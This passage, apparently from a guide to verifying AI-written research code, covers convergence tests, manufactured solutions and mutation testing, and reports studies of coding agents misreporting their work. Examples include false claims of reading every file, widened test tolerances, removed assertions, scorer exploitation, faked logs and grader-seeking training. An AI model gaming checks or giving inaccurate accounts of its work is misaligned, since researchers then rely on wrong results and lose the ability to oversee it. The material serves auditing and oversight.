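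The comparison can't reveal a fault that both programs contain. Roy advises caution for this reason in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*. Agreement with an unverified program proves little, and new programs often borrow algorithms from older ones. An agent may also copy from the reference code. In early trials of the finite element study, agents searched outside their workspace for the reference programs, so Hamdi and colleagues had to isolate them.

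Comparison suits ports and rewrites best, but a program that handles a special case of a new method can also provide a partial check.

### Exact and manufactured solutions

Many simulations solve differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes in space or time. Some simple problems have an exact solution, which the program's output should approach. But a simple problem may leave part of the code untested. Roy describes a fluid between two parallel plates, one of which is moving. The fluid's speed changes linearly from one plate to the other. The diffusion term depends on the curvature of this speed profile, which is zero, so a program with the wrong diffusion coefficient would still pass the test.

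The method of manufactured solutions avoids this by working backwards. The tester invents a solution, works out which problem it solves, and gives that problem to the program. Take a rod of length 1 whose temperature T obeys

d²T/dx² = s(x)

where x is the distance from the left end and s describes heat added or removed along the rod. Suppose the tester chooses T = x⁴. Differentiating twice gives s = 12x². The temperature at the left end is 0, and the slope of the temperature at the right end is 4. The program receives s and these two boundary values, and it should return x⁴.

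The solution does not need to describe a real rod, because verification concerns only the mathematics. Roy recommends sines and exponentials and warns against solutions whose derivatives vanish, since every term in the equation should affect the test. This example uses x⁴ only to keep the arithmetic short.

Agents can do some of this work. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes one that generates manufactured solutions and runs the tests on them. But if the agent misreads the equation, it may omit the same term from both the solver and the manufactured problem, and the test will pass. A person should therefore derive s from the written specification, or at least check the derivation.

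The method applies when the tester can add source terms and boundary values to the program, which may mean changing its code. It works best for smooth solutions, so shock waves are difficult. It also won't find mistakes that affect only the program's speed or its tendency to crash.

### A convergence test with numbers

A program can't calculate the temperature at every point along the rod. It uses a grid of points a distance h apart and replaces the derivatives in the equation with differences between neighbouring points. This causes an error that should shrink as the grid becomes finer. With a second-order method, halving h should divide the error by about four. If E is the error, the observed order is

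p = ln(E on coarse grid / E on fine grid) / ln(h on coarse grid / h on fine grid)

Suppose an agent writes a second-order solver for the rod. The table compares a correct version with two that treat the right-hand boundary wrongly. It gives the size of the error at the right end, where the true temperature is 1.

| | Correct code | Low-order boundary formula | Boundary slope 1% too small |
|---|---|---|---|
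| Error at h = 0.1 | 0.0300 | 0.5700 | 0.0700 |
| Error at h = 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.2925 | 0.0475 |
| Error at h = 0.025 | 0.0019 | 0.1481 | 0.0419 |
| Observed order, first two grids | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Observed order, last two grids | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

For the correct code, the first observed order is ln(0.0300 / 0.0075) / ln(2) = 2.00, as it should be.

The low-order version estimates the slope from the last two points of the rod instead of from points on either side of its end. Its error does shrink, so a test that checked only for improvement would pass, but the order of about 1 reveals the fault.

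In the last version, the agent used a slope of 3.96 instead of 4. The error levels off near 0.04 and the observed order falls towards zero, because the program is solving a slightly different problem and refining the grid cannot correct that. If the program were run only on the coarsest grid, the error of 0.07 could be mistaken for an ordinary effect of the grid.

Real problems usually have no known solution, so researchers often compare three grids with one another:

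p = ln[(medium result − coarse result) / (fine result − medium result)] / ln(r)

Here r is the ratio between successive grid spacings. This version of the test does not detect the wrong slope. The faulty program gives temperatures of 0.9300, 0.9525 and 0.9581 at the right end. These differ by 0.0225 and then 0.0056, a ratio of 4, so the observed order is the expected 2.00. But the results are converging on 0.96, and the true answer is 1. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on fluid simulation, warns that a result can approach a stable numerical value without approaching the true one.

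A low observed order can have causes other than a coding mistake. The tutorial obtains an order of 1.786 for the flow in an air inlet, where theory predicts 2, and suggests stretched grids, shocks and turbulence modelling as likely reasons. NETL's *MMS-EX03*, a test case for a fluid simulation program, gives another possible reason. If the tester refines the grid but keeps the time step fixed, the time step contributes a constant error, which can make the total error level off and lower the observed order. Roy also advises keeping the errors from rounding and unfinished iterations at least 100 times smaller than the grid error.

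*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, states that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. *Rigorous Code Verification* points out that the test misses a bug whose error shrinks at the same rate as the numerical method's own error. For example, a bug that triples the error of a second-order method on every grid leaves the observed order at 2. The paper proposes predicting the size of the error on a particular grid as well as its rate of decline.

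Combining methods is therefore sensible. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) audited its solvers with grid refinement, manufactured solutions and an independent benchmark. In the manufactured-solution test, one solver for flow through porous material had an observed order of accuracy of 2.00.

Some simulation software also allows a more direct check of boundary terms. In MOOSE, a framework for physics simulations, each object in the input file adds a known term to the equations. Song and colleagues built a program that reads those terms and compares them with the intended equations without running the simulation. This catches missing or incorrect terms only if the list of intended terms is right. When the list came from a model's interpretation of the request, the check could carry the model's mistakes into the code.

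### Relations that must hold when the input changes

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer for any realistic input, but researchers know how the answer should change when the input changes. A metamorphic test runs the program on an original input and a changed one, then checks whether the two outputs have the expected relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and notes that one relation can be used to check the program on any number of generated inputs.

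In the borehole task, a steeper bed must give a smaller true thickness for the same drilled length. For 20 metres of drilling, correct code gives 18.8 metres at a dip of 20 degrees and 18.1 metres at 25. The faulty code gives 8.2 metres at 20 degrees and 19.8 at 25, so it fails this test. The agent's own doubling test was also metamorphic, but the faulty code passes it.

Useful relations often come from the structure of the problem. Rotating a whole molecule should not change its energy, and converting every input from feet to metres should not change the physical result. Reading the same files in a different order should not change the output, and testing this would have exposed the fault in the Willoughby–Hoye chemistry scripts. In structural mechanics, *FEM-Bench* (2025) lists equilibrium, symmetry and energy consistency among the field's standard checks.

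Testing a relation misses any fault that preserves it, which is why the generic checks in the finite element study were weak evidence. A relation may also be plausible but false. For example, an agent might propose that adding data always narrows a confidence interval, which is untrue for some datasets. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls the source of relations the approach's perennial weakness, because people often guess them. It argues that mathematical optimisation is a rare exception because its theory supplies relations that provably hold. The group should write down why each relation must hold before using it to reject code.

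### Recovering known values from simulated data

The bayesm project tested its samplers on simulated data with known true values. Over many such datasets, a routine's estimates should centre on the true values if the method is unbiased, and their spread should match the routine's reported uncertainty. About 95% of its 95% intervals should contain the true value.

Testing a routine on simulated data catches biased estimates, wrong standard errors and parameters in the wrong order. It misses any wrong assumption that the simulator and the routine share. If both ignore the correlation between repeated measurements of one patient, the test will pass, but the intervals for real patients will be too narrow. The tester should therefore write the simulator separately from the routine. The method suits most estimators, as long as the tester can simulate realistic data and run many repetitions.

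Checking only the averages is a common mistake. Suppose a study has estimated two growth rates, a and b, and needs thousands of random pairs that reflect the uncertainty in both. A covariance matrix describes that uncertainty. It contains the variance of each rate and their covariance, which measures how far they vary together. A standard recipe splits the matrix into a triangular matrix L and its mirror image, the transpose Lᵀ:

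intended covariance = L × Lᵀ

The routine then multiplies independent random numbers by L and adds the means. For variances of 9 and 5 and a covariance of 3, the rows of L are (3, 0) and (1, 2). By default, NumPy returns L and SciPy returns Lᵀ. If an agent switches libraries without noticing this difference, the code multiplies by Lᵀ, and the pairs it generates have the covariance Lᵀ × L.

| | Intended | Faulty code |
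|---|---|---|
| Means of a and b | As specified | As specified |
| Variance of a | 9 | 10 |
| Variance of b | 5 | 4 |
| Covariance of a and b | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of the two variances | 14 | 14 |
| Standard deviation of a − b | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The means are right because the random numbers average to zero whether L or Lᵀ multiplies them. The covariance matrix also passes several general checks: it is symmetric, both variances are positive, and their sum is still 14. A test with uncorrelated rates would also pass, because L and Lᵀ are then identical. But the reported uncertainty in the difference between the two growth rates is 12% too large.

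The right test compares the covariance of the generated pairs with the intended value of 3. The number of pairs matters because a sample covariance varies by chance. For n pairs from a normal distribution, its standard error is approximately

√[(9 × 5 + 3²) / n] = 7.35 / √n

With 100 pairs the standard error is 0.73, so a result near 2 could occur by chance. With 10,000 pairs it is about 0.07, and the gap between 2 and 3 is almost 14 standard errors. A tolerance of 0.3 would then accept correct code nearly every time and reject the faulty version.

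Checking the intervals alone is less sensitive here. A 95% interval for a + b from the faulty code would contain the true value 93.7% of the time. In a test with 1,000 simulated datasets, chance shifts the observed percentage by about 0.7 points either way, so the fault could easily go unnoticed.

### Planting defects to measure the tests

A group can use mutation testing to measure how well its tests catch errors. It makes several copies of code that it has good reason to trust, plants one defect in each and counts how many the tests catch. The table shows the results for four defects planted in the borehole script. "Caught" means that at least one test failed.

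| Planted defect | Result for 20 m drilled at 25 degrees | Agent's three tests | With a 60-degree test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion to radians | 19.8 m | Missed | Caught |
| Sine instead of cosine | 8.5 m | Caught | Caught |
| Division by the cosine | 22.1 m | Caught | Caught |
| Blank dip treated as zero | 18.1 m, which is correct | Missed | Missed |

The agent's tests catch two of the four defects, and the 60-degree test catches a third. Catching the fourth requires a test that runs the script on a record with no dip and checks that the script stops. The tests must also accept the correct code, since a test that rejects everything would catch all four defects.

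The result depends on which defects the group plants. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) argues that the usual small changes to program syntax, such as replacing a plus with a minus, don't capture errors of scientific meaning. Its evidence covers only very small programs with a single output. For research software, it makes sense to include mistakes that have already occurred in the field, such as swapped indices, wrong units and participants assigned to the wrong category. A defect that the tests miss needs a closer look, because it may expose a gap in the tests or may be a harmless change that never affects the program's output.

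When an agent repairs a real bug, the old code can be used to check the agent's test, which should fail on the old version and pass on the new one. Xu and Wu automatically ran each passing check on the old code and told the agent the result. Compared with a general reminder to consider its evidence, this reduced the share of runs that ended without any relevant passing test by 7.8 percentage points. The tests became better evidence, but the agents' success at repairing the bugs did not detectably change, so the code still needed an independent check.

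## Checking what the agent says it did

An independent test can show that code is wrong, but it can't show whether the agent's report of its work is true. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent correctly created four to-do files, then reported that the number of open items had risen from 6 to 14, when the real total was 10.

An agent's report that its tests passed can be true even when its code fails other tests. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents tasks in small web programs and scored the results with hidden tests. When the project contained a one-page rules file, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed. In those steps its own tests had passed, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The agent had read one rule strictly and made the program require an extra key with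 certain requests. The task had not asked for this, and the hidden tests never sent the key.

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Right code | The result a group wants | Four files created, wrong total reported |
| Wrong code | The agent's own tests passed, but most hidden tests failed | An agent reported that database tables would exist, but its code never created them |

Comparing an agent's report with the record of its actions can expose false claims about what it did. The code can still be wrong when the report is true, and finding those errors requires an independent test.

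### What agents misreport in real sessions

Yang and colleagues studied what agents get wrong in their reports by collecting conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was false or unsupported. They sorted the 339 claims they could classify into four categories and eleven narrower types.

| What the agent misreported | Share of the 339 claims | Example | What would have settled it |
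|---|---|---|---|
| How much the work achieved | 69.3% | A plugin passed a start-up test with a stand-in for the real service; the agent said it should start normally, and it hung | The conditions under which the test ran |
| What it observed | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" from output filtered down to one line, which showed only that a code checker had run | The full output |
| Why something happened | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without ruling out the others | A check that separates the possible causes |
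| Which object or version the evidence concerned | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version "deployed and healthy", but the health check described the old one | The version named in the check's output |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. In 110 of the claims that overstated success, the agent had left out part of the work, and in 71 the code didn't handle a condition the agent had promised it would. In another 56, the agent treated an intermediate result, such as the plugin's start-up test, as proof that everything worked. Some of these claims came with real edits and passing checks, but those established less than the agent claimed.

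These shares cover only the false claims that somebody noticed. Users easily notice when a feature that an agent called finished doesn't work, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the false claims that nobody noticed.

To estimate an overall rate, the researchers separately sampled 435 work reports and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), 100 of which had two or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence or contradicted the record. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers couldn't settle some claims but kept those reports in the total. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to log their work in public repositories, so other users may see different rates.

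Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something an agent had done, and 22.58% of these episodes involved an inaccurate account of the agent's own work. Problems became less frequent over time, but inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of them. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 2.99%. Yang's team drew its admitted cases from this study's annotations, so the two studies are not independent.

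### A program that checks reports

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a work report with the record of the agent's commands, outputs and edits up to that point. It isn't given later events, such as a user's complaint. It splits the report into claims and looks for the evidence behind each one. Its instructions follow the four categories in the table, so it checks what the work covered if the claim is of success, and which version the test ran on if the claim is a test result. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant evidence and a reason.

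When the researchers asked a model specific questions to check 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when they just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The two procedures also differed in other ways, so the specific questions may not explain the whole improvement. The published scores imply that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful.

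The detector is sometimes too strict about evidence. In one case, an agent said that an installation had created a file, and the detector flagged the claim because the agent never looked at the file afterwards, although a successful installation normally creates it. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. A group could use such a tool to decide which claims to read first, but the tool would still miss about one in eight unfaithful claims.

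### Claiming to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a simpler kind of false claim. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent must review a set of files and explain how it scoped the review, and its account is checked against the files it read. The five tasks are to write a planning brief from a software team's backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and review three code repositories. Each model can take in all of a task's files at once, and the prompts don't encourage lying.

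Each of 12 models attempted each task 20 times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to that file. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

Leaving a file unread can be reasonable if the agent discloses it, but in 80.4% of incomplete runs the agent did not. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The table shows results for six of the models.

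| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: disclosed the gap | Incomplete runs: didn't mention it | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

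Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention what it had left unread, so a reader can't assume that the agent read everything just because its report mentions no gaps. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to hide an incomplete review.

Each task contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The misses came mostly from unread code, not from the false claim itself. When an agent had read all the lines needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, and otherwise only 1.8% of the time. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew that some files remained to be checked.

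Splitting the work among several agents improved coverage but did not make the reports reliable. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, helper agents that report back to the main one. This made the models more likely to touch every file. But when a review was incomplete, their reports omitted this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

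The headline rates apply to long, demanding reviews, and an agent that edits one short script has far less to skip. The researchers made the tasks large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Evidence that agents report honestly

Other evidence is more favourable to agents. Dhuri could read the commands that Claude Code and Codex CLI ran before each final message, and in all 288 steps the agent had run the tests before writing that message. An automated screen for tampering, covering all four agents and 504 steps, found no added instruction to skip a test and no case in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. The screen did flag 45 steps in which agents had removed assertions from existing test files, 101 lines in total.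 These removals may be legitimate when the task changes what the program should do, so the count alone doesn't show misconduct.

Agents also sometimes disclose their own shortcuts. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents work on research problems and a separate program scores their solutions. Agents exploited flaws in the scoring four times, and in two cases their notes revealed the shortcut before Ganesan found it in the scores. One agent, building the smallest model that could add numbers, moved some of the model's parameters into fixed constants, which the scorer didn't count, and listed this under "review risk". Another, searching telescope data for planets, wrote in its notebook that certain categories of signal had no limit on credit, then submitted 240 doubtful signals in one of them.

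Such disclosure is useful only if somebody reads the notes, and it didn't stop either agent from taking the shortcut. But agents in the same project reported mistakes in Ganesan's tools instead of exploiting them. In three runs without human involvement, the agents failed to beat the known records and said so plainly in their final reports.

The best current models also cheat rarely in at least one set of tests, though rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI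 and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

However, a low cheating rate doesn't imply a low rate of false reports. Gray Swan counts shortcuts such as tampering with a scorer or deleting another team's file to free up space. An agent can avoid all of these and still write "all files reviewed" after reading only most of them. OverclaimBench predates the GPT-6.2 models, so its rates may be too high for them, but we can't tell from the cheating scores by how much.

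Results also depend on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for forbidden shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for two older models, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each.

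### Why agents misreport

One likely cause is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the final message, "I reviewed all 60 files" gets the same score whether or not it is true. On a short task, the model may do the work and report it truthfully. On a long task, doing the work takes much more effort, but claiming to have done it is just as easy.

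Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could produce false reports. The grader may have rewarded false claims because it couldn't detect them. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported, so the grader never had a false claim to penalise. They didn't test either explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but still hid the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

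In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that training can have this kind of effect. They took an early and a late version of o3 from a single training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

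| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than the earlier version's did. The experiment shows that this kind of training can make a model favour its grader over honesty. It doesn't show how many of today's false work reports have that cause, because it measured broken promises and used old versions that lacked the safety training released models receive.

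An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive anyone. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can behave in ways that earn high reward without reasoning about reward. Some false reports have ordinary causes. The agent that reported "All clean" had filtered the errors out of its own view, and an agent that relies on a subagent may pass on a false claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues and Yang's team both compare statements with records without judging motive. A research group can do the same, because a false "validated" damages a paper equally whatever its cause.

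### How far this applies to research code

None of these rates comes from a sample of research software. Yang's and Tang's teams studied general programming, and Dhuri's tasks were small business applications. The finding that 37% of reports contain a false claim may not hold for a geologist's borehole scripts, for example. The rate for research software could be lower, because many research tasks involve a single short script, or higher, because researchers ask for things like validation that are hard to do but easy to report as done.

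The kinds of false claim that agents make in other software probably carry over to research software better than the rates do. Researchers use the same agents, which edit files, run commands and summarise the results in the same way. An agent that presents an old health check as a check of a new version of a website can also present an old comparison as a check of a new version of an analysis. In one research case, Poldrack's agent wrongly reported that a brain-imaging tool was running on the graphics processor.

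In OverclaimBench, agents admitted that their review was incomplete somewhat more often when vetting mathematical proofs, the task closest to science, than in the other tasks. One task is too little evidence to show that agents are more candid about scientific work, but it is a reason not to assume they are less candid.

Tang's count probably misses false reports about silent errors like the geologist's, because it includes only reports that the developer objected to. Ganesan describes a research example in which the agents reported honestly but a check was wrong. The agent that set up the scoring for one unassisted run reversed it, so a better solution would have received a lower score. An automatic validation, an adversarial audit and an independent check of the result all missed this. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two scores disagreed but didn't work out why.

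### Auditing a report

Asking the agent whether its report is accurate is a weak check. The AI Security Institute, quoted by CyberScoop, found that models which cheated "did not reliably report this behavior when asked". A research group needs a log of the agent's commands and their outputs, stored where the agent can't edit it. Faked records are rare but possible. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into OpenAI agents that broke out of a security test. It found clear signs of faked commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 session records. Ganesan's system avoids the problem by logging the commands itself and rescoring every solution in a fresh environment.

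With a trustworthy log, a person can audit a report in four steps.

1. Rerun the tests in a clean copy of the project that the agent can't reach. A test may have passed only because of a file left in the agent's workspace, or the agent may never have saved its last change.
2. Compare the test files before and after the agent's work. Look for removed assertions, wider tolerances and new expected values, and ask for a reason for each.
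3. List what the agent didn't run or read. This includes skipped tests and any input file that no command opened. An opened file may still be mostly unread: in OverclaimBench, 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.
4. Match each claim to a command, its output and the version of the code on which it ran. If no command matches, treat the claim as unsupported.

A few commands cover most of the first three steps for a Python project that uses Git, a program that records every saved version of the files. In these commands, START is the version before the agent began, and FINAL is the version it delivered.

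```
git clone PROJECT audit
cd audit
git checkout FINAL
git diff START FINAL -- tests/
git checkout START -- tests/
pytest -ra
```

The `git diff` line shows every change to the test files. The next line restores the group's original tests but keeps any test files the agent added. The last line runs all the tests and lists those that fail or don't run. The auditor should install the project's required packages first, and also check for changes to test settings stored outside the `tests` folder.

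Matching the agent's claims to the commands it ran takes longer because somebody has to read the log. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on the claims that people will act on. In research, those are the claims that support a published number, such as which data the script included and what the agent compared the results with. Checking them is more urgent than checking whether the agent counted the items on a to-do list correctly.

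### One "validated" report, line by line

Suppose the geologist's group had written two tests before delegating the borehole task. For 20 metres of drilling, the correct thickness is 18.13 metres at a dip of 25 degrees and 10.00 metres at 60 degrees. Both tests allow an error of 0.01 metres. The agent confuses degrees with radians as before, adds six tests of its own and returns a longer report:

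> I added a dip correction to the thickness script and applied it to all 40 boreholes. All 8 tests pass, and the existing tests are unchanged. I validated the results against the cliff-face measurements and redrew the summary figure with the corrected values.

The geologist compares each claim with the log and the saved versions of the files.

| Claim | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
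| Added a dip correction | The new function is in the final version | True |
| Applied it to all 40 boreholes | The last run read 40 records and wrote 40 | True |
| All 8 tests pass | The last test run ended with 7 passed and 1 skipped; the 60-degree test needed a missing package | False |
| Existing tests are unchanged | The agent widened the tolerance of the 25-degree test from 0.01 to 2 metres | False |
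| Validated against the cliff-face measurements | The agent listed the folder that holds the measurements, but no command opened the file | False |
| Redrew the figure with the corrected values | The plotting command ran before the agent added the correction | False; the figure shows the drilled lengths |

The two false claims about tests hid the coding error. At 25 degrees the faulty code gives 19.82 metres, which is off by 1.69 metres and so passes with a tolerance of 2 metres. At 60 degrees it gives about minus 19 metres, but the test for that angle never ran. When the geologist restores the original tests and installs the missing package, both tests fail, while the six tests the agent wrote still pass.

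This audit found the coding error only because the group had written good tests. Without them, the geologist would still have learned that nobody had compared the results with the cliff face and that the figure was out of date, but would have missed the error, because the agent's six weak tests would have passed in the clean copy too.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should name each check, the conditions under which it ran and what remains to be done. For the same work, the agent could truthfully have written: "My six tests pass. Your 25-degree test passes only with a tolerance of 2 metres, and your 60-degree test did not run. I have not compared the results with the cliff-face measurements, and the figure needs redrawing." That version gives the geologist a reason to look at the 25-degree test first.

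## Reviewing code with other models and with people

A careful reviewer could have found the geologist's mistake without running the code, because the line that passes the `dip_deg` column to the cosine function does not convert it to radians. The reviewer would probably also have noticed the code that turns a blank dip into zero, which none of the tests in the borehole example caught. A reviewer can work out how the code would treat inputs that nobody thought to test.

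Reviewers can also spot omissions, such as a step in the specification that the code never carries out. Review is less reliable when a fault depends on a detail outside the code, so a group needs tests as well. Few reviewers would remember which library returns a triangular matrix and which returns its transpose, but a test on 10,000 simulated pairs exposes the difference.

### Who should review the code

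The easiest reviewer to set up is the same model in a fresh session. It doesn't carry over the reasoning that produced the code, but it has the same training and may have the same misconception. Another Claude session might well have approved the mortality mistake that both Claude models kept making in the fisheries study.

Agents also often fail to act on their own reviews. The physicist Fang Zhou, in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, cites a study of 800 agent runs. In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of the analyses, the agent found a flaw in its own work but reported the unrevised conclusion. Reviewers, whether models or people, should therefore be able to block the code.

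Zhou requires the reviewing model to come from a different company than the coding model, because language models tend to favour their own output and models from the same family may share blind spots. The pipeline's records are inconclusive on whether this helps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per trial from GPT-5.6 Terra, also an OpenAI model, compared with 2.2 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.6 from DeepSeek's model, so it wasn't obviously lenient toward a model from the same company. But there were only five or ten trials with each coding model, the coding models differ in quality, and a strict reviewer can still miss a mistake that both models tend to make.

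*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using agents in economic theory, points out a limit of using any second model to review the first one's work. If the reviewer fails to refute a claim, that shows only that the attempts it made didn't work. It could still pass a false claim backed by a simulation that ran with only one set of random numbers.

An expert in the subject can judge whether the calculation is the right one, even if neither model can. In the fisheries study, an ecologist would have asked why nobody had checked for collinearity.

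The most independent option is for a second person to rewrite the code from the specification without looking at the first version. If only one of the two programs is wrong, they give different numbers, so nobody has to notice a suspicious line. This option takes the most time, and any mistake in the specification will end up in both programs. Using the same model to write the new version also removes much of the benefit.

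### Planted defects in an X-ray astronomy pipeline

Few groups know how many faults their reviewers miss. Zhou measured this in a pipeline whose agents analyse data from IXPE, a satellite that records the polarisation of X-rays from objects such as black holes. When the analysis needs a new tool, a coding agent writes it. The tool must then pass automatic checks, which run its tests twice, look for placeholder code and scan the text for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results.

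A reviewing agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, then receives the instructions for the tool, the changed code and the results of the automatic checks. It has no memory of earlier submissions, because other researchers found that a claim of prior approval makes reviewing agents more likely to approve unsafe code. If it approves the code, a person decides whether to move the tool into the trusted version of the toolkit.

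For the trial, Zhou planted 65 defects, one at a time, in copies of the toolkit and also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect.

| Kind of defect | Planted | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by the reviewing agent | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, without a banned phrase | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
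| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or tool description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects designed to evade the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The cases that produced wrong results are the most relevant to silent errors. Four of them appeared twice, once with a good test and once with a test that missed the error: a flipped sign in an angle, a confusion of degrees and radians, calibration data from the wrong period, and histogram bins shifted by half a bin. The automatic checks stopped all four when the test was good but none when the test missed the error. The reviewing agent caught all four of those missed errors by reading the code.

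The remaining 11 wrong results are weaker evidence. They came from objections the pipeline's reviewing agent had raised during earlier analyses, so it had already shown it could find these errors. The score of 15 out of 15 therefore provides little evidence about errors the reviewer would normally overlook.

The reviewing agent contributed the most to catching defects. When Zhou switched off either the phrase scan or the tests, the agent caught every defect that the missing check would have stopped. In both runs it also rejected the one defect that had got through before, although that defect had not changed, so its verdict on the same code can vary between runs.

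The reviewing agent caught some similar errors during the pipeline's ordinary work. It found test files containing typed-in results that were described as coming from real data. It also rejected a plotting tool that treated a missing catalogue as an empty one and reported success.

However, a person found the most serious fault in the trusted code. A human-written function dropped one of the satellite's three detectors and added uncertainties directly instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Independent uncertainties of 3 and 4 would therefore give 7, when the correct total is √(9 + 16) = 5. The pipeline reviews each new change, but this function was already in place. A group that reviews only the agent's changes can miss a fault in older code that the new code depends on.

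### Why the reviewer rejected sound code

The reviewing agent also rejected 40 of the 69 changes without a planted defect, or 58%. A reviewer that rejects this often would catch many defects by chance. Random rejections at the same rate would have stopped about 27 of the 47 planted defects that reached the review, whereas the agent stopped 46. Another language model read the agent's reasons and judged that 44 of those 46 rejections named the planted defect.

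In most of its rejections of sound changes, the reviewer also identified a real problem. The trial classed a change as sound only on the basis that nobody had planted a defect in it. The reviewer had instructions to judge both the code and its tests, and it usually objected that the tests were incomplete. Suppose the geologist's agent had converted degrees to radians but had written the same three weak tests. The code would be correct, but a reviewer could fairly reject the change because those tests would also pass without the conversion. The trial would count this as a false rejection.

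Zhou also tried eight models from five companies as the reviewer. Each caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most sound changes. All 113 of these rejections included criticism of the tests, but the three models' verdicts varied when they received the same package again, so the verdicts were partly due to chance.

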